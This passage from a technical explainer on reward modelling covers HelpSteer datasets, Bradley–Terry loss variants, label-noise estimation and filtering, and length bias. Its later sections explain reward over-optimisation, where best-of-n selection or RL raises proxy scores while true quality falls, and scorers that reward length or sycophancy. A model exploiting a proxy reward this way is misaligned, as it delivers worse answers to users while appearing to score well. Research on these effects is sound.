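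### Do comparisons contain more information than ratings?

The human ratings and comparisons mostly agree. The correlation between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings is 0.90. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness rating was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4 percent of cases.

Comparisons can also separate responses with the same rating, because each rating covers a range of quality. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons are more fine-grained than ratings.

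However, some of this consistency could be due to chance, because annotators weren't allowed to choose a tie. If three people each picked one of the two responses at random as "slightly better", all three would pick the same one a quarter of the time. With five people, at least three would always pick the same one, and NVIDIA kept only the three most similar choices.

The training results are stronger evidence that the comparisons add something. NVIDIA trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings and then trained it further on pairs. The real comparisons raised its RewardBench accuracy from 93.0 to 93.7 percent, while pairs made from the ratings lowered it to 92.9 percent. The comparisons were also better for DPO. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, the model trained on them scored 40.4 percent, compared with 32.6 percent for the model trained on pairs made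 from the ratings.

### One pair, four losses

NVIDIA used this data to compare four ways of training a reward model. Suppose the correct moon response, A, has a helpfulness rating of 4 and the incorrect one, B, has a 1. The annotators say A is much better, so the preference strength *m* is 3. Partway through training, the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2.

**Regression** compares each score with its rating. Both are off by 1, so the mean squared error is

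$$\frac{(3-4)^2 + (2-1)^2}{2} = 1$$

**Plain Bradley–Terry** uses only the gap between the scores and the fact that A won:

$$-\log \sigma(3-2) = 0.31$$

**Margin Bradley–Terry**, the loss Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts the preference strength from the gap:

$$-\log \sigma(3-2-3) = 2.13$$

**Scaled Bradley–Terry**, which NVIDIA introduced, multiplies the plain loss by the preference strength instead. This has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data:

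$$-3\log \sigma(3-2) = 0.94$$

The differences are clearer when the reward model is exactly right or has the ratings reversed:

| Scores for A and B | Regression | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 4 and 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 4 | 9 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With the margin loss, a pair still has a considerable loss at a gap of 3, so training keeps widening a gap that already matches the annotators' judgment. The scaled loss is small at that gap and large when the reward model makes a serious mistake. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair changes the model. If the model scores the preferred response 1 and the other 4, the scaled loss is almost three times as steep as the margin loss, but if the scores are reversed, the margin loss is about 3.5 times as steep.

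The scaled loss may also reduce the effect of label noise. Annotators are more likely to choose the wrong response when the difference is slight, and slight preferences have the lowest weight.

### Results on RewardBench in 2024

NVIDIA trained all the reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The October 2024 results are averages over RewardBench's four main categories and exclude the older test sets.

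| Loss | Trained directly | Trained after helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% | |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, extrapolated | | 94.1% |

Regression on helpfulness and scaled Bradley–Terry did about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the data. The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is. The best results came from training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons. The reverse order gave only 92.2 percent, possibly because Bradley–Terry scores start far outside the rating range of 0 to 4.

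Extrapolation requires no further training. NVIDIA took the difference between the model's weights before and after the scaled Bradley–Terry stage and moved the weights further in the same direction. It tried various distances and kept the one that worked best.

The smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful. NVIDIA tried three learning rates for each method, tested several saved versions of each model, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which inflates the results somewhat. RewardBench's maintainers also found 42 HelpSteer2 prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a test prompt. Without those prompts, the 93.7 percent model scored 93.3, a drop as large as the gain from extrapolation.

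The methods also differ in what their scores mean. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, the scale people used for rating, and each number on it has a description. On RewardBench responses, the extrapolated model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. NVIDIA therefore recommends regression for filtering data with a fixed threshold, and Bradley–Terry for reinforcement learning, where it considers Bradley–Terry's higher accuracy more important. It calls the regression scores "well-calibrated" mainly because they stay within the rating scale, which doesn't show how often the preferences they imply are right.

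### Combining several scores into one

A reward model can have a separate output for each attribute, but choosing between two responses usually requires a single number. For its first HelpSteer2 reward models, NVIDIA used a fixed formula:

$$\text{score} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

A response rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence gets 7.6. A clearly written but false response, rated 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 4 for coherence, gets 2.45. Complexity and verbosity don't affect the score. NVIDIA chose the weights that best separated good and bad responses to RewardBench prompts, so the weights don't reflect anyone's view of how much correctness should matter.

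In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so predicting them separately adds little. This may be why predicting helpfulness alone worked slightly better than predicting all five attributes.

ArmoRM, an open reward model from June 2024, changes the weights depending on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, reasoned that safety should count for a lot when a user asks about something dangerous, and very little when the user wants help with mathematics. They built the model in three steps:

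1. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters, replaced its output with 19 new ones, and trained only these by regression on ratings from eight datasets.
2. Many of the 19 scores were higher for longer responses. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, *r*′<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − λ<sub>i</sub>*r*<sub>verbose</sub>, and chose λ<sub>i</sub> so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.
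3. They trained a small network, the gate, to read the prompt and produce 19 weights that add up to 1.

The final score is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

where *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the weight of attribute *i* for prompt *x*. ArmoRM scored 90.8 percent on RewardBench's four main categories, or 89.0 with the older test sets included. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6 with them included.

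A user can see from the 19 scores why a response did well. But the final score is harder to compare between prompts, because the weights depend on the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a tool for studying how reward models work internally, warns against treating ArmoRM as if it measured quality in one fixed direction. The gate was also trained on pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, which does not prevent prompt offsets.

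Training a reward model on attribute ratings can help even if the developer later uses only its Bradley–Terry score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network to produce both a Bradley–Terry score, learned from response pairs, and attribute scores, learned from HelpSteer2 ratings. They then used this and other reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses to unfamiliar prompts, and scored the choices with a larger reward model. As the number of responses grew, some of the other models chose responses that they scored higher but the larger model scored lower. The jointly trained model's choices kept improving, and its Bradley–Terry score alone worked about as well as an average that included the attributes. The larger reward model stood in for human judgment, so its biases could affect the result.

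### HelpSteer3 and later models

In *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA moved from numerical ratings to written feedback (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators wrote two to ten sentences about each response, beginning with a phrase such as "The response is mostly helpful". The five possible phrases run from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", so the feedback still includes a five-step rating. Other annotators then used the feedback to edit the responses. NVIDIA trained one model to write such feedback and another to make the edits.

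*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of 40,476 comparisons, with no ratings from 0 to 4. The dataset adds code, science and 13 languages other than English, and its annotators had relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. The paper reports a kappa of 0.890, again calculated after keeping only the three most similar annotations for each pair and removing pairs with wide disagreement.

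The preference strengths in this dataset may depend on which company supplied the annotators. Scale AI's annotators most often gave overall preferences near −2 or 2, while those from Translated, who judged the prompts in other languages, most often gave preferences near 0. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so the responses differed less. If training was the cause, "better" means something different depending on the company, but the scaled loss would give it the same weight in both cases.

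NVIDIA also stopped using RewardBench, because the best models scored above 95 percent and some pairs could be solved with irrelevant clues, such as how a mathematical answer was formatted. The extrapolated model from 2024 did much worse on two harder tests, scoring 70.7 percent on RM-Bench, where the wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word, and 66.9 percent on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The best new models trained with the scaled loss reached 82.4 and 73.7 percent. Part of this gain came from a newer starting model, which scored 77.3 and 68.6 percent when trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons.

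Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, did better still. With 32 scores averaged per response, they reached up to 85.5 percent on RM-Bench and 78.6 percent on JudgeBench. Even one of these scores takes more than 100 times as much compute as a score from an ordinary reward model. These models learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning. An earlier NVIDIA model, trained in 2024 to imitate the annotators' written reasons, scored only 88.1 percent on RewardBench.

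In May 2025, NVIDIA considered generative reward models too computationally demanding for most reinforcement learning, but by December it was using one for reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained on HelpSteer3 and other preferences to predict a helpfulness score for each of two responses and a ranking of the two. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar model to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. *RLBFF* (2025) instead turns HelpSteer3's written feedback into yes-or-no judgments about specific principles. Its generative reward models compute a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

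*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) replaces the judge's overall score with the average of its scores on separate criteria, much as UltraFeedback's users had done with GPT-4's ratings. It also compares every response with one from the same open model, Gemma 4 31B, instead of comparing the trained model's responses with one another. This gives each prompt a fixed reference point, but the same score can represent different levels of quality on different prompts because Gemma answers some better than others.

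## Estimating wrong labels in five public datasets

NVIDIA could measure disagreement in HelpSteer2 because several people judged each response. Many preference datasets contain only one judgment per response or pair, so researchers can't measure disagreement between people directly. They can instead train a model on the labels and look for labels that contradict its predictions.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise in five public datasets. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for mislabelled data, and used the share of samples it flagged as their estimate.

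| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer (NVIDIA's first) | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's chatbot comparisons) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (pairs of Reddit comments) | Reddit votes | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A flag can have causes other than a wrong label, so the high figures are probably far above the true error rates. If SHP's figure were its error rate, its labels would be barely better than coin flips.

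### How Cleanlab flags a label

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method behind Cleanlab. For labels of "good" and "bad", it works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, such as four. Train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels in the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.
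2. Take all the examples labelled good and average their predicted probabilities of being good. This average is the threshold for "good". Compute the threshold for "bad" in the same way.
3. Flag an example labelled bad if its predicted probability of being good reaches the threshold for "good", and vice versa.

Suppose the threshold for "good" is 80 percent. A response labelled bad is flagged if the classifier gives it an 85 percent chance of being good, but not a 75 percent chance. The thresholds correct for a classifier that is overconfident about one of the labels.

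Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. For a preference dataset to meet it, annotators would have to misjudge obvious cases as often as close ones. Pan and colleagues criticise other methods for making this assumption, yet their own noise estimates depend on it.

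*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats such flags as candidates for human review. Pan and colleagues report no review of their own flags.

### Good responses that lost a comparison

Cleanlab needs one label per example, but HH-RLHF and SHP contain only pairs. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they converted the pairs, even in the appendix that describes their use of Cleanlab. They almost certainly split each pair and labelled the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, because HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half of the 321,600 samples.

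Splitting turns a relative judgment into an absolute one. Suppose two responses both explain the moon illusion correctly and an annotator prefers the clearer one. The other is labeled 0. A classifier given only this response may well predict that it is good, and Cleanlab will then flag the label even though the annotator made no mistake.

The problem may be worse for SHP, although its sample count matches neither the number of training pairs nor twice that number. Stanford built SHP from Reddit threads, counting a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another but got a higher score. The same comment can therefore be preferred in one pair and not in another. If three comments score 10, 40 and 200, in order of posting, the middle one is preferred to the first but not to the last. Splitting these pairs into separate samples labels the same text both 1 and 0, and no classifier can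 predict both.

Cleanlab's estimate can reach about 50 percent even when every label is correct. This happens when the classifier has learned nothing and the labels are split evenly between 1 and 0. The classifier's predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so each threshold falls near the middle of that distribution, and about half of each group crosses the threshold for the opposite label. SHP's estimate of 47.77 percent is close to what such a classifier would produce.

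The low figures don't necessarily mean that few labels are wrong, either. For the three datasets with ratings, Pan and colleagues labelled a response 1 if its rating was above the median and 0 otherwise. The errors they report for HelpSteer imply that only about 10 percent of its test labels belong to the smaller class. A classifier that gave every response the more common label would contradict about 10 percent of the labels, however many were wrong.

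Some of the flagged labels are probably wrong. UltraFeedback's labels, for instance, come from GPT-4's overall scores, in which Argilla found a bug.

### Comparing the estimates with measured agreement

Agreement between people offers a rough check. If two people each independently choose the wrong response with probability *e*, they agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². The 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to an error rate of about 16 percent.

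Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators 63 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 25 percent wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants judge pairs from the dataset. They agreed with the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 33 percent wrong labels. Both estimates are below Cleanlab's 39 percent, even though they count every difference in taste as an error.

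The accuracy of existing models on SHP puts an upper limit on the share of labels that were flipped at random. If that share were 47.77 percent, a perfect model would match only 52.23 percent of the labels. Stanford's best published model matches 72.8 percent of the test labels, so at most about 27 percent can be random flips. Predictable errors could be more common, because a model can learn them. For instance, Reddit users see a comment's score before they vote and tend to upvote comments that already have high scores.

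HelpSteer's 3.58 percent, by contrast, looks too low, since HelpSteer2's annotators agreed only moderately about helpfulness before filtering.

### What random flips do to score gaps

Suppose a fraction *p* of people prefer response A to response B, and each recorded label is then flipped with probability *e*. A label favours A if the person preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the person preferred B and a flip occurred. The share of labels favouring A is

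$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

At *e* = 0.2, this share can't go above 80 percent, even if everyone prefers A. The largest score gap the data can support is therefore log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. A model that always identifies the better response will also have a measured accuracy of only 80 percent, because a fifth of the test labels are wrong.

| Gap without flips | People who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Gap with 20% flips |
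|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The order of the responses doesn't change, but the gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. A reward model trained on enough of this data could rank responses perfectly while greatly understating how strongly people prefer the better ones.

Wu saw this when training reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the labels swapped. Swapping 10 percent at random reduced the smaller model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer who checks only pairwise accuracy could easily miss this much noise. The smaller model's average score gap halved with about 16 percent of the labels swapped, and the larger model's with about 33 percent. The formula's prediction for small gaps, 25 percent, is between the two.

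Enough label noise does lower accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, and their RewardBench score fell from 84.3 percent with the original labels to 53.2 percent with random ones. The safety score stayed above 74 percent until every label was random, so some preferences are easier to learn from noisy data than others.

More data can compensate for random noise in the labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much a model can improve by training against a reward model learned from *M* comparisons. They prove that if the model can move far enough from its starting point, the improvement grows roughly with the square root of log *M*. This holds both for perfect labels and for labels with the random variation of the Bradley–Terry model, although the noise makes the improvement smaller.

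### Hard pairs and differences in taste

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Annotators will rarely get an obvious pair wrong, but may do little better than chance when both responses contain a long mathematical argument. An average flip rate of 20 percent could mean 5 percent on easy pairs and 45 percent on hard ones. The ceiling on the gap would then be 2.94 for the easy pairs and 0.20 for the hard ones, instead of 1.39 for both.

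Wu tested uneven errors by swapping 30 percent of the labels in three ways and counting how many test pairs the smaller reward model then ordered differently. Random swaps changed the order of 20 percent of the pairs, swaps on the pairs with the largest score gaps changed 23 percent, and swaps on those with the smallest gaps changed 40 percent. The last method reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas annotators who guess would still be right half the time, so natural noise on hard pairs should have a smaller effect.

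A disagreement may also not be an error. If 64 percent of labels favour A, perhaps 73 percent of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are flipped, or 64 percent prefer A and nobody made a mistake. Both cases produce the same data and the same score gap. Asking more people won't distinguish them, but asking the same people again might, because people are unlikely to repeat a random slip but should repeat a settled preference.

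But some preferences may not be settled. Wu had participants choose a response and then showed them the other one as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a response that explained Lucifer's link to the planet Venus, then praised the other response, which incorrectly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment suggests that asking annotators to justify their labels is a poor way to catch mistakes, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

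### Training on the labels that fit best

Pan and colleagues use their noise estimates in SelectiveRM, a training method that ignores some of the labels. Ordinary training compares each label with the model's prediction for the same response. SelectiveRM can also compare it with the prediction for a similar response, and it leaves the worst matches out. For each batch of training data, it takes these steps:

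1. Convert each prompt and response into a vector *z* with a language model that stays fixed, so that similar texts have similar vectors.
2. Predict a score for each response with the current reward model.
3. Compute the cost of matching the label *r*<sub>i</sub> of one response with the predicted score *r̂*<sub>j</sub> of another (or the same one):

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

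4. Find the cheapest set of matches that covers only a fraction κ of the labels and predictions.
5. Update the reward model to reduce the prediction error ℓ on those matches, and ignore the rest.

A label and a prediction match well when their texts are similar and the label is close to the prediction. Suppose a batch contains five correct explanations of the moon illusion, four labelled 1 and one labelled 0. If the model predicts high scores for all five, the 0 doesn't match any of them well, so the method, called partial optimal transport, will probably leave it out. Pan and colleagues set κ, the share of the data used in training, to 1 minus Cleanlab's noise estimate, so an estimate of 20 percent means that training uses 80 percent of the data.

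SelectiveRM was tested by flipping 20 percent of the training labels in three datasets and measuring the mean squared error on unaltered test labels. The reward model was a small network on top of an existing one.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction (adjusts the loss for estimated flip rates) | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
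| CSGN (models how wrong labels arise) | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| ILDE (best earlier method) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM reduced the error by 11 to 36 percent compared with ordinary training, but by only 1 to 8 percent compared with ILDE. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher safety score on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, when trained with rewards from SelectiveRM (0.745) than with rewards from the ordinary reward model (0.727).

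These tests flipped labels at rates that depended at most on the label itself, so they don't show how well the method handles errors concentrated on hard prompts. Random flips are a common test because they are easy to add. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which corrects suspect labels for DPO, also swaps up to 30 percent of pairs at random in its tests.

Pan and colleagues also left out HH-RLHF and SHP. They chose the three datasets with the lowest noise estimates so that the test labels would be reliable. Their rule would discard nearly half of SHP, and much of the discarded data is probably correct.

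### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can keep every pair and change the loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the version for DPO (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)):

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{recorded order}) - e\,L(\text{reverse order})}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the better response scores 2 points higher. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is flipped. With *e* = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. Since 80 percent of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label. The errors cancel on average, though any single pair can still train the model in the wrong direction.

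The correction becomes unstable as *e* approaches 0.5 and fails at 0.5, where the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. Using Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF would mean dividing by 0.22, which multiplies random variation in the numerator by 4.5. The estimate for SHP would multiply that variation by 22. Overestimating *e* also makes the score gaps too wide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20 percent.

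One flip rate for the whole dataset also can't be right for both easy and hard pairs. With *e* = 0.2, the formula corrects too much where 5 percent of labels are wrong and too little where 45 percent are.

### Voting and human checks

Several reward models can also vote on whether a label is right. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But reward models seldom make independent errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench directly or indirectly used the same base model or used very similar training data.

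Liu and colleagues combined voting with human checks to clean a collection of 40 million public preference pairs. People first verified a small set of labels, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it worked. A group of language models then labelled similar pairs, with some of the human-verified examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on the results, looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, producing about a million pairs.

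No people reviewed the remaining pairs. One rule kept about 5 million pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and also with either the language models or the best reward model so far. Under another rule, the language models judged any pair whose label contradicted the best reward model.

The final training set had 26 million pairs. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 85.8 percent on seven tests, compared with 73.8 percent for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than the one trained on the small starting set alone.

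In a smaller comparison, human filtering made the largest difference, raising the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by a vote of language models raised it by only 0.1. In a separate test, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 percent when annotators had only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 percent when they also had guidelines for each pair and could look things up. Some wrong labels are therefore probably due to missing information rather than carelessness.

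Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added the pairs back, which raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6 percent. If the two responses in most of these pairs had been about equally good, reversing the labels should have helped little, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. This doesn't show that all 14 million discarded pairs, 35 percent of the collection, were mislabelled.

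### What filtering removes besides errors

A filter based on a model's predictions removes labels that the model can't predict, and some of these are correct. A reward model that scores confident answers too highly may give a low score to a response that rightly admits uncertainty. If the filter drops the annotator's correct label, the next reward model is less likely to learn to avoid this error. Liu and colleagues' second rule reduces this risk by sending contradicted labels to other judges, whereas SelectiveRM ignores the labels that fit worst.

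Filtering can also remove minority preferences. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer a short explanation of the moon illusion and 27 prefer a detailed one. The correct score gap is 1. A filter that treats the 27 as errors leaves 100 percent agreement, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss will then keep widening the gap. The short explanation still ranks first, but the scores no longer reflect that about a quarter of people prefer the detailed one.

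## Length bias: when the score rewards something other than quality

Random label errors make score gaps smaller, but a reward model with enough data can still learn the right ranking. More data doesn't remove a consistent bias. If raters tend to favour longer responses, training on more of their labels only makes the model learn that tendency more precisely.

Suppose two explanations of the moon illusion are equally good, but 60 percent of raters prefer the longer one. The correct score gap is 0, but the gap that fits the labels is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the measured share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by half a point, so more comparisons bring the estimate closer to 0.41 rather than to 0. Testing the reward model on the same raters' labels won't reveal the problem, because a model that has learned their bias predicts their choices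 better than one that hasn't.

### How much scores favour length

Chosen responses are longer on average in all four preference datasets that Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) examined in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. The strength of the pattern varies: a rule that picks the longer response agreed with 52.4 percent of the HH-RLHF labels it was applied to, and with 70.0 percent of the human judgments of MT-Bench responses. Two of the four datasets were versions of UltraFeedback, and the length difference was statistically clearer in Argilla's version, which averages aspect ratings, than in the one based on overall scores. Argilla's change therefore doesn't seem to have made the labels less dependent on length.

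Reward models learn length bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, measured the correlation between score and length for 33 reward models on RewardBench and found an average absolute value of 0.29. They also compared responses from five language models under three instructions: answer normally, give as much detail as possible, or be as concise as possible. Eight of the ten highest-ranked reward models gave the same language model very different win rates depending on the instruction, and also did poorly on a small test of length bias.

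LLM judges can have the same tendency. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 compared responses that a single model had written to the same prompt. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one when the difference in length was large enough. But the paper points out that the longer responses may have been better.

Changing a single feature of a response and comparing the scorer's choice with people's can separate the two explanations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. In one example, people preferred a response with specific technical details, while the preference models chose a vague one that listed broad topics.

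Another way is to grade quality separately, as *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did for answers to medical questions. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to get lower grades for safety-critical qualities.

### When the longer answer is better

Shorter answers can leave out things the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how models respond when they know that a user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88 to 70 percent. The share of optional items fell more, from 45 to 23 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer fell from 530 words to 152, but its share of decision-critical items fell less, from 96 to 89 percent. A scorer that preferred the longer answers would often have been right.

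The value of extra length also depends on the prompt and on how long the response already is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reward models' scores rose with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. It also cites a study by Bu and colleagues, in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Bu and colleagues then tried a reward model that learned how much length should count for each prompt. A language model trained with it wrote shorter responses than one trained with an ordinary reward model (228 tokens against 261). GPT-4o preferred the first model's responses 37 percent of the time and the second's 28 percent.

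### Choosing the best of 16

A small bias matters more when a developer samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose first that the scorer makes only random errors. True quality among the responses to a prompt has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

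Its expected quality is only half of that. A response can win because it is good or because the noise was in its favour, and the expected contribution of each is proportional to its variance:

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

The two variances are equal, so a score of 2.5 implies an expected quality of 1.25. The developer still gains from choosing, but the winning score is twice the expected gain.

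Now suppose the scorer also adds one point for each standard deviation of extra length, and length has nothing to do with quality.

| What the score contains | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's length, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Quality and noise | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Quality, noise and length | 3.06 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Quality and length | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

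The length bonus raises the winner's score from 2.50 to 3.06 and lowers its quality from 1.25 to 1.02. In the last row, the developer also removes the noise, for instance by averaging many scores. Quality recovers somewhat, but the winner becomes even longer, because noise no longer hides the differences in length. With 1,000 responses instead of 16, the winner would be 2.3 standard deviations longer than average.

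In this example, quality still improves with more responses because extra length does no harm. In practice, a response can become so long that its quality falls while its score keeps rising.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, selected responses or trained a language model for high proxy scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

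The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They described the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For choosing the best of *n* responses, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold scores followed

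$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning, and α and β depend on the proxy. (This β is not the β in DPO.) The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, and choosing from more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

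Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because selection picks out responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They suggest, for example, that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit. They had seen models trained in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Random noise like that in the best-of-16 example can't explain the fall, because it only makes quality rise more slowly than the score.

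Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the gold model was trained on human preferences and any length bias it had counted as true quality.

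Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not relieve the problem and may have made it worse.

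Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. The square-root rule that Aouad and colleagues proved for *M* comparisons fills this gap. Its full form also includes *K*, the KL divergence the developer allows, and the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

This agrees with the early part of the 2022 curves, where quality rises with the square root of the divergence. It also suggests where to stop. Ten times as many comparisons raise log *M* by 2.3, which justifies choosing from roughly ten times as many responses. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses per prompt, the square root of log *M* explained 99 percent of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak quality, although log *M* itself did almost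 as well. The formula still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But the labels had no bias relative to the gold model, so the result doesn't show that more data would help when raters favour length.

### Subtracting the length trend

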